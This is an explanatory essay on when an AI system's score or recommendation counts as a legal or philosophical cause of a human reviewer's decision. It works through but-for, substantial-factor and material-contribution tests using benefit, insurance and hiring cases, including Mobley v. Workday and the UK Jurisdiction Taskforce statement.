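# When an AI System Counts as a Cause of a Human Decision

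## What it means for an AI system to cause a human decision

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies now show their staff a score, ranking or recommendation from an AI system before a decision. A person still makes the decision, or at least signs it. Whether the system's output was a cause of that person's decision is a question for both law and philosophy, and the answer affects who has to pay when the decision turns out wrong.

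Suppose a woman loses her job and claims unemployment benefit. The agency's AI system checks her claim against wage records and outputs a recommendation to deny it. A caseworker opens the file, sees the recommendation and signs the denial. The caseworker is the reviewer, meaning whoever makes or signs the decision once the output is available. The claim was valid, and the woman goes three months without the money.

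### Cause, responsibility and blame

Someone who asks whether the system caused the denial could be asking about factual cause, legal cause, responsibility or blame, and people can easily switch from one to another within a sentence.

A factual cause is something that helped bring an event about, regardless of who is to blame. Whether the AI system's recommendation contributed to the caseworker's signing is a question of factual cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, an entry on Anglo-American law, groups such questions with whether smoking causes cancer, since courts want the best available science and fault is irrelevant. Lawyers and philosophers have several tests for factual cause (the but-for test, substantial factor, the NESS test, causal models), and they give different answers in some ordinary cases.

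A legal cause, or proximate cause, is a factual cause that the law treats as close enough to the harm to carry liability. The encyclopedia's example is *Regina v. Blaue*, in which an attacker stabbed a woman who then refused medical treatment on religious grounds, knowing that she would die without it. The stabbing was clearly a factual cause of her death. It is harder to say whether it was also the legal cause, and scholars still dispute whether a court that decides this is finding a fact or making policy. Judges use stock phrases to decide, saying that the cause must be direct, the harm foreseeable, and the link no coincidence. The encyclopedia calls these phrases "bromides" and says that people wrongly treat them as synonyms. In the benefit file, legal cause would be hard to settle because the caseworker's own choice comes between the output and the denial.

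Courts mostly ask what caused a harm, which here is the woman's three months without income. The recommendation could have caused that harm only through the denial. Causing a decision is also different from causing a wrong decision. If her claim had been fraudulent, the same recommendation might have caused the same denial, and the denial would have been correct.

People usually treat factual cause as a yes-or-no matter. Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, made responsibility a matter of degree. They set it at 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other conditions that must change before this one becomes decisive; anything that is no cause at all gets 0. Their example is an election. If Mr. B wins 6–5, any one of his voters could have sunk him by switching, so k = 0 and each has degree 1. If he wins 11–0, five others must switch before a single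 vote decides anything, so k = 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. (These are not shares. Eleven voters at 1/6 each come to 11/6, so a court could not use the numbers as they stand to split a bill.)

Blame depends on what a person knew. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes a doctor whose treatment kills a patient. The doctor may well have degree of responsibility 1 for the death but perhaps no blame, because the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. A person's degree of blame is roughly their expected degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have blame 1/10. Halpern adds that in law, what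 someone should have known may matter more than what they knew.

Suppose the manager who bought the benefit system thought it had a 2% chance of tipping any given valid claim into a denial, it did so with the woman's claim, and the manager's degree of responsibility for that denial is 1. The manager's degree of blame is still only 0.02. But if the test reports on her desk showed a 30% chance, and she should have read them, her degree of blame rises to 0.3.

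These calculations don't settle moral questions. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and alternatives. On their account, President Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but whether dropping the bombs was wrong is a separate question that depends on what else he could have done.

### Why the output matters when nobody can sue the system

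In English law the woman could not sue the AI system itself. The fullest recent account of the legal position is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026. The Taskforce is an industry-led group supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, who heads civil justice in England and Wales as Master of the Rolls. Six barristers, led by Matthew Lavy KC, wrote the Statement and consulted the public on a draft in January and February 2026.

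The Taskforce's legal statement is not law, but some judges will probably follow it. Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), an announcement from one drafter's chambers, notes that English courts have cited and followed the Taskforce's earlier conclusions on cryptocurrency. The statement does not propose reforms, and Lavy told the Law Gazette that the drafters "deliberately avoided" any opinion on what the law should be.

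The Statement covers non-deliberate harms in private law. As Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, it leaves out the use of AI by public authorities. (Whittaker sat on the expert group that advised the drafters.) It therefore would not cover a claim against the state benefits agency in the woman's case. If she had claimed on a private income-protection policy instead, and an insurer's clerk had signed the same denial on the same kind of output, private law would apply, but the causal question would look the same.

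According to the law firm Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce reasons from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality, so they cannot be liable, and liability has to fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use them. Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for an employee's wrong even when the employer did nothing wrong itself, but it requires the wrongdoer to be a person. An insurer could therefore be vicariously liable for a clerk who misused an AI system, but not for the system itself.

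Whether the output was a cause still matters because some claims depend on it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a claimant must show that the development of faulty AI, or somebody's use or misuse of it, caused the harm. Suppose the developer trained the system on bad records. That mistake could affect the woman's case only through the output. If the output played no part in the denial, her claim against the developer over the training fails. She could then pursue only the agency and the caseworker, for anything they themselves did wrong.

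The chain of causation could also break earlier, between the developer and the system's behaviour. In its reply to the draft, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) warned against treating behaviour that a system has "learned" as a new event that cuts the developer off from the harm. Neither the developer nor the system could then be held liable, and injured people would face what the association calls a "justice gap". The Taskforce's final position partly addresses this worry. It considers it "highly likely", as quoted in the law firm Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, that a developer or deployer (or both) would be liable for harms from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A more drastic remedy would be to allow claims against the system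 itself. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, mentioned that option in a discussion paper without proposing it, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*.

### The output, the deployment and the developer's conduct

"The AI system caused it" can refer to the system's output in a particular case, the agency's choice to deploy the system, or something the developer did in building it. Lavy thinks the choice to deploy usually matters most. "In the real world there's a user," Lavy said at the launch, and in most real examples the cause of harm is the use of AI, or sometimes the decision not to use it.

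Treating the agency's deployment of the system as the cause is a sensible way to find a defendant, but it explains a single denial less well. The agency deployed the system for every claimant, while the output differs from file to file, so the deployment alone cannot explain why this woman lost her benefit and the next person in the queue kept his.

The three can differ in other ways too. Suppose the agency, relying on its new system, halves the time caseworkers get for each file. In one case the system recommends payment, but a hurried caseworker misreads a wage slip and denies the claim. The deployment helped cause the denial, even though the output recommended payment. Or suppose the developer builds a sound system and the agency loads it with last year's wage records. The output is then wrong and may well lead to a wrong denial, even though the developer made no mistake.

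Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, prefers to call harm "AI-mediated" rather than caused by AI. Kim worries that a court that thinks of the system as an autonomous agent will overlook the human conduct behind the output, which is often spread over many people and firms. That seems right, but the output can still be a cause, just as a misprinted timetable can be a cause of someone missing a train even though a person misprinted it.

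Deploying an AI system involves several smaller acts. In *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, Mayrhofer (2025) distinguishes the person who works with the system from the enterprise that put the two together, and argues that the enterprise is often the better target for a claim because victims can identify it more easily and it usually has more money. Starting from German law, Mayrhofer argues that an enterprise must select, instruct and supervise its people with care. It has similar duties for its technical devices, and must also coordinate the people and the devices. A failure in any of these duties could be the cause a claimant is looking for.

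A deployer can be liable even when it has done nothing wrong. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* recounts the Taskforce's example of an NHS trust (a public hospital body) that uses another company's diagnostic tool. The trust cannot delegate its duty to keep patients safe, so it could be liable for a fault in the tool even after taking every reasonable step. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

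A case similar to the benefit file has already reached the courts in the United States. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency worked with private contractors on software that used logic trees, branching sets of rules, to process claims and identify fraud. According to Justia's case summary, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a claimant could receive a fraud finding for failing to return a questionnaire or for picking certain multiple-choice answers. The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. Four claimants sued three contractors and nineteen members of the agency's staff, so the suit covered both developers and deployers. Gilman lists faults that litigation and journalism later revealed: the system did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes, it ran on incomplete data, it miscalculated, and its notices led people to admit to fraud without meaning to.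 Some of these look like faults of design and others like faults of use, and one wrongful finding could involve several.

The appeals court did not have to decide which act caused which finding. It ruled for the agency's supervisors in 2023 because the claimants had not shown a breach of clearly established law. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a Michigan court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in a separate class action. The deployer paid in that case, but the settlement did not establish which act caused which finding either.

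### Six ways an output can relate to a decision

A is the AI system's output, H is the decision the reviewer would reach from their own reading of the file, and D is the actual decision. Each is 1 for deny and 0 for pay. In the woman's file, A = 1 and D = 1, but H is not yet known.

| Case | A | H | D | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 1 | 0 | 1 | The caseworker is in doubt and, left alone, would give the claimant the benefit of it. The output settles the matter. |
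| Confirming | 1 | 1 | 1 | The caseworker reads the file and finds grounds to deny. The output points the same way. |
| Overridden | 1 | 0 | 0 | The caseworker sees the recommendation to deny and pays anyway. The mirror image (0, 1, 1) is a denial against a recommendation to pay. |
| Rubber-stamped | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | The caseworker copies the output on every file, so D = A whatever H would have been. |
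| Redundant | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | Two systems each return "deny", and the caseworker denies if either does. |
| Screened-out | 1 | none | 1 | The software closes the claim, and the file never reaches a person. |

H, what the caseworker would have concluded without the output, is hard to determine because she may not know it herself once she has seen the output. Mayrhofer reviews research showing that people both over-rely on automated advice (automation bias) and under-rely on it (algorithm aversion). Either tendency could change how she reads the file before she is aware of having formed a view.

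H is also missing from the paperwork. The decisive, confirming and rubber-stamped cases can all leave the same record, a recommendation to deny with a signature underneath, so the woman's file could be any of them. Rubber-stamping describes how a caseworker treats many files, and even a long run of agreement doesn't prove it, because a careful reviewer working with a very good system would also agree with it most of the time.

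Real outputs are often scores, so using this notation requires somebody to choose the cut-off above which a score counts as 1. The notation also omits reasons, so it does not distinguish a caseworker who denies for the reason the system gave from one who denies for a better reason of her own.

A case that software screens out before any reviewer opens the file is a borderline example of an AI system causing a human decision. Michigan's automatic fraud findings came close to this, since the feature was meant to decide claims without a caseworker. When no reviewer is involved, the relevant human decision is the earlier choice to let the software close claims on its own.

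## The but-for test

Under the but-for test, X caused Y if Y would not have happened without X. This is the usual starting point for factual cause in criminal law and in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the test's appeal to the importance people place on whether someone made a difference. It seems odd to hold someone liable for harm that would have happened anyway, however badly they behaved.

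The standard English example is *Barnett v Chelsea & Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, reported in 1968. Three night-watchmen came to a London hospital on New Year's Day 1966, vomiting after drinking tea. The casualty doctor did not see them and had the nurse send them away with advice to contact their usual doctors. One of them, Mr Barnett, died of arsenic poisoning about five hours later, and his widow sued. The judge agreed that the hospital had fallen below the proper standard of care, but it did not have to pay, because even if the doctor had admitted Mr Barnett, there was little or no chance that he would have received the antidote in time.

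An AI triage system in that casualty department might score Mr Barnett as low-risk, leading the doctor, who would otherwise have come down to see him, to send him home. The score would then be a but-for cause of the doctor's decision, but still not of the death.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects English courts to use the same but-for test for AI harms and, as Whittaker reports, sees no particular difficulty in applying it. The Taskforce accepts that opaque systems can make causation hard to prove but, according to Mishcon de Reya, regards these problems as "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields. That may be right about proof, but courts must first decide what "without the output" means, which is also difficult.

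### What to put in the output's place

The encyclopedia illustrates the problem with the example of a tugboat whose life preserver someone culpably destroys. A crewman later falls in and drowns. To ask what would have happened without that act, we have to imagine something in its place. The answer depends on whether we imagine a sound life preserver hanging on its hook or one that heavy seas had already wrecked.

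The comparison case is the imagined alternative to what happened. For an AI system's output, it could be no output, the opposite output, or a correct one. The result of the but-for test for a single file can differ depending on which is used.

In the private version of the woman's claim, an insurer's clerk decides whether to pay out on an income-protection policy. The insurer's system scores each claim from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be invalid, and shows "deny" at 60 or above. Someone has loaded another worker's wages into the woman's record, so she appears to have been earning during the months when she says she had no job. Her claim scores 78. The clerk is undecided, sees the score and denies the claim. Without the system, the clerk would have paid, so this is a decisive case.

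Suppose also that the score would have been 64 with the correct wages in the record, because the woman has changed jobs often and the system counts that against her.

| Comparison case | What the clerk would have seen | What she would have done | Was the score of 78 a but-for cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | The file alone | Paid | Yes |
| Opposite score | "Pay", at 22 | Paid | Yes |
| Correct score | "Deny", at 64 | Denied | No |

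The output tipped the decision, but the data error did not. (If the correct score had been 35, the clerk would have paid in all three rows, and nobody would need to argue about which row to use.)

The disagreement can also run the other way. Suppose the clerk had noticed that a form was missing and meant to deny the claim before she looked at the score. In this confirming case, she would still have denied the claim with no score, so by that comparison the wrong score made no difference. But a correct score of 12 might have surprised her enough to go back through the file, find the form behind another page and pay. The wrong score may therefore have cost the woman her money when compared with a correct one. An insurer whose defense is that its clerk "would have denied it anyway" has answered only the question of what would have happened with no score.

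The opposite score is the least useful of the three for deciding who should pay. It does show how much the system influences the clerk, but a score of 22 may be one that no careful insurer's system would have given this claim.

### How the breach fixes the comparison

In a negligence claim, the breach determines which of these alternatives the court considers. The claimant has to identify a breach, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, and the court then imagines the same events without it. *The ‘but for’ test of causation in Australian law*, a guide by the law firm Carter Newell, identifies Justice Edelman's account in *Lewis v Australian Capital Territory* (2020) as the leading modern statement of the method. Edelman's method is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Mr Lewis had spent 82 days in prison unlawfully. If the authorities had followed the law, he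 would have spent the same 82 days there lawfully, so he got only nominal damages.

In the insurance case, the result of the but-for test depends on which breach the woman alleges. If she complains that the insurer loaded the wrong wages, the clerk would have seen a score of 64 and still denied the claim, so she loses on causation. If she complains that no careful insurer would have used such a poorly tested system, the clerk would have had no score and would not have denied the claim, so she wins on causation. If she complains that the clerk should have phoned her old employer, the score would still have been 78, but the clerk would have learned that the wages belonged to somebody else and paid the claim.

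A well-advised claimant will look for a breach without which the result would have been different. She must still prove that it was a breach, and carelessness is often easier to prove in a data entry than in a decision to deploy a system that many competitors also use.

The test compares the actual output with the one reasonable care would have produced, which may still be wrong. The woman's claim was valid, so a score of 64 pointed to the wrong answer too. Even when a careful developer builds the system and a careful insurer supplies good data, it will score some valid claims above 60. A claimant who shows only that the output was wrong has therefore not shown that reasonable care would have produced a better one.

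Leaving every other fact unchanged is hard. Suppose the insurer cut its clerks' time per file from twenty minutes to ten, and could do so only because the system does the first reading. If a court removes the system but keeps the ten-minute limit, it imagines a clerk with half the usual time and no help, which no insurer would have planned. The sensible course is to remove the consequences of the breach along with the breach itself. The clerk in the comparison case then has her old twenty minutes, and may well have found the mistake in the wages herself.

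The but-for test can also count a coincidence as a cause. Suppose the wrong wages delay the woman's claim by a day, so it goes to a stricter clerk, who denies it without opening the score. She would have been paid without the data error, so the error passes the test, even though what was wrong with the data had nothing to do with the denial. The encyclopedia describes an American case, *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch*, in which a tree fell on a speeding train that would have been elsewhere at another speed. One response is to ask whether the aspect of the conduct that made it negligent was necessary for the harm. Speeding as such arguably was not, because an even faster train would also have missed the tree. The same reasoning would rule out the data error as a cause, since a delay of a different length might have sent the file to a more lenient clerk.

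### Proving what a person would have done

Once the court has fixed the comparison case, someone has to prove how the clerk would have acted in it. In the encyclopedia's tugboat example, the question is whether anyone would have thought of the life preserver, thrown it in time and far enough, and got it close enough for the crewman to reach. Each step is a guess about what people would have done in a situation they never faced. In a civil case, the claimant must show that her version of what would have happened is more likely than not.

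A claim can fail the but-for test even when the breach is clear. Carter Newell cites *Adeels Palace v Moubarak*, which arose from a shooting at a restaurant that had no security guards. The High Court of Australia rejected the claim because there was no evidence that a guard would have prevented the attack.

A 2025 Victorian case, *Mulcahy & Co Accounting Services v Porter*, more closely resembles advice that informs a decision. An accountant used his client's confidential offer for a business when he prepared a rival bid. The trial judge held that this deprived the client of his chance to buy a stake in the business. The Court of Appeal disagreed for two separate reasons. The judge had not found that the accountant received the offer before the meeting where the rivals made their deal, and by then the rivals already had all the commercially important information from other sources.

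Both points apply to AI outputs. A score that reaches the clerk after she has signed cannot have caused her to sign, so the log of when she opened it may matter more than her memory. A score that only repeats what she had already read in the file may have added nothing.

Some Australian states restrict what claimants can say about their own hypothetical choices. In New South Wales, section 5D of AustLII's *Civil Liability Act 2002* (2002) requires a court to decide what the injured person would have done "subjectively in the light of all relevant circumstances", rather than what a reasonable person would have done. But anything she said after the harm about what she would have done is inadmissible unless it goes against her own interest. Queensland has the same exclusion, while Victoria has none, though its courts treat such evidence with caution because hindsight and self-interest influence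 it.

According to Colin Biggers & Paisley's *Plaintiff's retrospective or self-serving statements not to be allowed into evidence*, the New South Wales Supreme Court applied the bar on such statements even to re-examination in the 2011 *Warragamba Winery* case. Re-examination is when a claimant's own lawyer questions them again after the other side has finished.

Suppose a surgeon carelessly passes on an AI system's estimate that an operation carries a 1% risk of paralysis, when the proper figure is 8%. The patient agrees, and the operation paralyses him. In a Sydney court, he could not testify that he would have refused at 8%. His lawyer would have to show that he would have refused from other facts, perhaps that he had turned down a safer operation the year before, or that the pain was mild and he was managing it with exercise.

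*Selak v National Tiles* (2026), another Victorian case that Carter Newell describes, is an example of such an inquiry. Mr Selak said that he would have paid $393,600 to exercise his share options if the company had given him a proper shareholders' agreement. The court looked at his circumstances at the time and did not believe that he would have. He had fallen out completely with the man who controlled the company, and he would have ended up with about 1.4% of it and no role there. He had called signing the agreement on offer "throwing good money after bad", and none of his own proposals had involved paying the price.

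In most cases covered here, though, a reviewer makes the choice and somebody else suffers the harm. The New South Wales exclusion covers only "the person who suffered harm", so it would not stop the insurer's clerk from testifying that she would have denied the claim whatever the score. Her evidence deserves at least as much suspicion as the harmed person's. She works for the defendant, may want to defend her own judgement, and cannot forget the output she has seen. A court would do better to rely on notes she made before opening the score, on how she decided similar claims before the system arrived, and perhaps on statistics.

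### Applicants whom software screens out

When software screens out an applicant's file before anyone opens it, no reviewer has made a decision that can be compared with a hypothetical one. The but-for question is then whether a person would have chosen the applicant if the file had got through.

Suppose 400 people apply for one job. Software forwards 40 of the applications to a recruiter, who hires one person. Without the software, the recruiter would have read all 400, so the software was a but-for cause of the other 360 applications going unread. But the average chance of those 360 applicants getting the job would have been 1 in 400, and almost none of them could show that they would more likely than not have been hired. An exception would be a nurse who was the only applicant with the licence the job required.

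The numbers change again if the complaint is that the filter was biased. Say 200 of the applicants are over forty, and the filter forwarded 10 of them when a fair one would have forwarded 20. The bias kept ten older applicants from the recruiter, but nobody can say which ten of the 190 who missed out. Each has about a 5% chance of being one of the ten, so all 190 would fail a strict but-for test, even though ten of them would have reached the recruiter if the filter had been fair.

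Discrimination law can avoid this problem. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. He claims, among other things, disparate impact based on age, which means that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) lists what such a plaintiff must show: a significant disparity, the specific practice, and a causal relationship between them. The effect to be explained is the gap between groups, so the ten missing places in the example would count even though nobody could identify the people who lost them.

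Judge Rita Lin also defined the injury broadly. To seek an injunction against the software, applicants need only show that they lost the chance to compete on an equal footing and that they intend to apply through Workday again. They don't have to show that they were qualified or would have got the job. If they ask for damages, their qualifications could matter, and the court could settle damages person by person at a later stage. That seems fair, because a biased filter harms every applicant it treats unfairly, including those who would not have been hired and so lost no wages.

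The age claim extends beyond applicants who were screened out. It covers people over forty whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend, provided the result went to the employer or was an automatic rejection. Workday says its system cannot reject anyone unless the employer participates in some way. Lin replied that the claim concerns participation in the decision, which is broader than automatic rejection. A "low" rating from Workday's skills-matching tool could qualify. But if the software merely applied criteria the employer had picked, Workday would be no more liable than the maker of a spreadsheet.

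*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that Lin let claims under California's own discrimination law go ahead in June 2026. In July the court refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling mid-case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in the latest filings, from 10 November, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

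Much of Workday's argument is about causation. It says that it is a vendor that made none of the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the great majority of those 15,000 people. If that is true, the people who were not scored have no AI output to challenge. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

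That last point is a but-for argument that the applicants would still be unsuccessful without the feature. It is weaker than it looks, because most job applications everywhere end in rejection or silence. It would be more useful to compare rejection rates for older and younger applicants for similar jobs. The plaintiffs do not seem to have that comparison either. Workday says that their expert had no age data to analyse and declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin has not ruled on any of this.

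### Describing the decision more finely

In a confirming case, the but-for test does not count the output as a cause if the comparison is with no output. This can seem wrong when the clerk plainly read the output and acted on it. One reply is to describe the decision more precisely. Suppose the clerk would have denied the claim on Thursday afternoon because of the missing form, but instead she sees the score and denies it on Tuesday at 10.14, giving undeclared wages as the reason. She would have denied the claim without the output, but the output was necessary for a denial at that time and for that reason.

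The reply has some support in the official commentary on the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes. Under the commentary's approach to harder cases, such as two fires that join to burn down one house, a court asks whether the house would have burned where, when and how it did without one of the fires.

But almost anything can change the manner of an event. If a cancelled meeting freed the clerk's Tuesday morning, the cancellation also counts as a cause of the denial at 10.14. So does the colleague who taught her to write "undeclared" rather than "unreported". The ordinary but-for test already counts many things as causes. According to the encyclopedia, Henry VIII's obesity was probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada, and describing events finely enough to remove every counterexample seems to make everything the cause of everything else.

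Courts have sometimes narrowed the reply by counting only changes that make the harm happen sooner. Under that rule, the score caused the woman to lose her money two days early, and she might recover two days' worth. The rule excludes the coffee break that delayed the denial from 10:00 to 10:14, but it still counts the cancelled meeting, which made the denial happen sooner.

A better limit is to describe the decision only as finely as the harm requires. The exact time and wording of the denial make no difference to the woman, but the reason may matter a lot. A claimant denied over a missing form can send it in next week, while one the insurer has recorded as hiding wages may struggle to get cover anywhere. If the output turned the milder denial into the harsher one, it caused that extra harm, and the but-for test gives this result without also counting the cancelled meeting. This limit helps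 only when the output changed something that mattered.

The but-for test fails under overdetermination, when two or more conditions are present and each is enough on its own to produce the result. Removing any one of them would not have changed the result, so the test counts none of them as a cause.

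## Substantial factor and material contribution

The standard example of overdetermination in American law is two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have destroyed it. Under the but-for test, neither person who started a fire has to pay.

Courts have resisted that result for more than a century. In the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co* (1920), Jacob Anderson sued over property that he said a fire from a railway engine had destroyed. According to CaseBriefsCo's summary, the fire smouldered in a bog beside his land until 12 October 1918, then flared up and burned his property shortly before one of that day's great forest fires arrived. The railway denied this, but the jury awarded Anderson $2,162.83. According to Casebriefs' summary, the court approved an instruction that let the jury find causation if the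 railway's fire was a "material or substantial element" in the damage.

Wisconsin's courts had another reason for making both negligent parties pay. *Kingston v. Chicago & N.W. Ry. Co.* quotes an 1898 decision saying that when either person's negligence is enough to cause the whole loss, each "adopts the conduct of his co-actor", and nobody can divide the damage between them. That reasoning doesn't work well if lightning started the second fire.

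The phrase "substantial factor" came from a debate about legal cause. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, traces it to an article that Jeremiah Smith wrote for the *Harvard Law Review* just before the First World War. Smith objected to the rule that wrongdoers escape liability for improbable consequences, and proposed asking whether the wrong was a substantial factor in the damage. He did not object to the but-for test for factual cause.

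### The second and third Restatements

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements that set out American common law as rules. Courts don't have to follow them but often do. Under its first Restatement of Torts (1939) and the Restatement (Second) of 1965, defendants in negligence cases generally were liable only if their negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm. In most cases, negligence also had to be a but-for cause to count as a substantial factor. The exception was for cases like the two fires, where each of two forces was enough to cause the harm alone. A jury could then find that the defendant's negligence was a substantial factor even though the harm would have happened without it, and even if nobody was at fault for the other force.

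The "substantial factor" test required a but-for cause in most cases, but not in all. Its name also suggests that the size of a factor's contribution matters, although size is irrelevant to the but-for test.

The Restatement (Third), published in 2010, drops the phrase. Its general rule is the but-for test. A separate rule covers multiple sufficient causes: if each of two causes was enough to produce the harm and both were operating when it happened, each counts as a factual cause. If a contribution is trivial, a court can excuse the defendant at the stage of legal cause. (A rival solution, the NESS test, asks whether a condition was a necessary part of some sufficient set.)

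The new rule could change the result for the woman with the income-protection policy. Suppose the insurer's clerk has noticed that the form is missing and has seen the score of 78, and either would have been enough for the clerk to deny the claim. The score fails the but-for test when the comparison is with no score, but it could count as a cause under the rule for multiple sufficient causes. If the clerk has not yet noticed that the form is missing, its absence is not operating on the clerk's decision, and the rule as written does not apply.

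### Doull v. Foster

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's decision in *Doull v. Foster* (2021) contains the fullest judicial argument about dropping the substantial-factor test. Laura Doull went to her doctor's practice three times in the spring of 2011, short of breath. Anna Foster, a nurse practitioner, attributed this to her asthma and allergies. In May Doull fell ill, and a hospital found blood clots in her lungs, which had led to a rare form of high blood pressure in the lungs. She died of its complications in 2015, aged 43.

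The jury found that Foster had been negligent in missing the clots, but that this had not caused Doull's illness or death. A defense expert had testified that the disease was already well established by the spring, so an earlier diagnosis would have made no difference. Doull's family appealed, arguing that the judge should have asked the jury about a "substantial contributing factor" instead of giving the but-for test because they had alleged several causes.

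All five judges upheld the verdict. The majority also ended the use of the substantial-factor test in most negligence cases, including those with multiple sufficient causes. In that rare kind of case, judges should now give the jury the example of two careless campers whose fires join and destroy a hunting lodge, and explain that each camper's negligence is a cause. The majority kept the old test for asbestos and other toxic exposures, where claimants often cannot show which exposure was necessary, but said it might reconsider.

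Justice Kafker, writing for the majority, argued that the test mixes factual cause with legal cause. A juror who has to find a "substantial" factor must decide whether Foster's mistake made a difference to Doull's health, which is a question of fact. The juror must also decide whether the difference was large enough to justify making someone pay, which is a policy judgment that courts already make when they decide legal cause. The test can then be too strict, if the juror excuses a defendant whose small mistake was necessary for the harm, or too lenient, if the juror is so struck by serious negligence that they never ask whether it changed anything.

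Kafker also thought that the family's argument rested on the common mistake of assuming that a harm can have only one but-for cause. A wrong score and a clerk's failure to phone the old employer can both be but-for causes of one denial, since correcting either might have prevented it. So a harm having several causes is not by itself a reason to give up the but-for test.

Dan Dobbs, who wrote a leading treatise on torts, had complained that substantial factor was "not so much a test as an incantation". Weigand, a defense lawyer who went on to represent Foster in *Doull*, opens his article with this line. The complaint is that the words give a jury no procedure. Jurors applying the but-for test can at least take the negligence away and consider what would have happened, but to apply "substantial" they have to decide for themselves what to measure and how much of it is enough.

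Justice Lowy, joined by Justice Gaziano, agreed with the result but defended the substantial factor test. He answered this kind of complaint by arguing that jurors applying the test consider what actually happened and whether the defendant's conduct played a part, whereas under the but-for test they consider what might have happened, which can become guesswork in a case with many causes. Lowy worried that defendants would exploit the but-for test with an "empty chair" defense, blaming somebody who is not on trial. An insurer could, for example, blame a software developer that the claimant hadn't sued.

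Lowy also thought the majority had borrowed the confusion from academic writing about other states. He counted four instructions in its supposedly simpler scheme: the plain but-for test, the but-for test with a reminder that there can be several causes, the campers example, and the old test for toxic exposures.

The empty chair is a fair worry, but Lowy's own account of the substantial-factor test weakens his defense of it. He said that, outside the rare two-fires cases, a substantial factor must make a difference to whether the harm occurs. If so, jurors must still imagine what would have happened without the defendant's conduct, but the instruction leaves that out. The majority also pointed to the court's earlier asbestos decision, *O'Connor*, where the court indicated that a judge giving the substantial-factor instruction should not require a but-for finding as well. Jurors could easily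 have taken the test to be weaker than Lowy described.

Massachusetts has since updated its model jury instructions to reflect the ruling. *Motor Vehicle Negligence* (2024) tells jurors that a negligent driver is liable only if the negligence "caused (or worsened)" the harm.

### Material contribution in English law

Under the English doctrine of material contribution, a defendant can be liable for a more than trivial contribution to a harm even when the claimant cannot satisfy the but-for test. Murray and Crawford's *Material contribution in fact* traces the idea from an 1866 Scottish pollution case, *Buccleuch v Cowan*, to *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* in 1956. Mr Wardlaw had breathed in silica dust at a steel foundry and developed a lung disease. Some of the dust came from grinders whose extraction system his employer had neglected, but more came from a hammer that nobody then knew how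 to make safe. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the grinder dust had contributed materially to the disease.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce added material contribution to its statement on AI harms after consulting on the draft. Whittaker describes it as another way for courts to deal with difficulties of causation. Mishcon de Reya reports that the doctrine already applies to industrial disease and clinical negligence, and that the Supreme Court has recently endorsed it more generally. It also reports that the Taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why the doctrine should not extend to AI.

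The Taskforce illustrates the doctrine with two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system. Both negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution over a threshold (summarised in Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026, *New tech, old law part 2*).

On those facts, the but-for test may work well. Suppose the threshold is 100 tonnes and each plant discharges 60. Without one plant's waste, the river would have had only 60 tonnes, so each discharge was necessary and each plant is a but-for cause. If each plant discharges 120 tonnes instead, either discharge is enough alone, as with the two fires.

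Mishcon de Reya says the doctrine covers contributions that were neither necessary nor sufficient on their own. For this to be true of every plant, there must be at least three. With only two, if the river would still have been over the threshold without the first plant's waste, the second plant's waste must have been enough by itself. With three plants discharging 60 tonnes each, any two are enough, so none is necessary, and none is sufficient alone. The same would be true of three careless fraud checks if an insurer denied every claim that at least two of them flagged.

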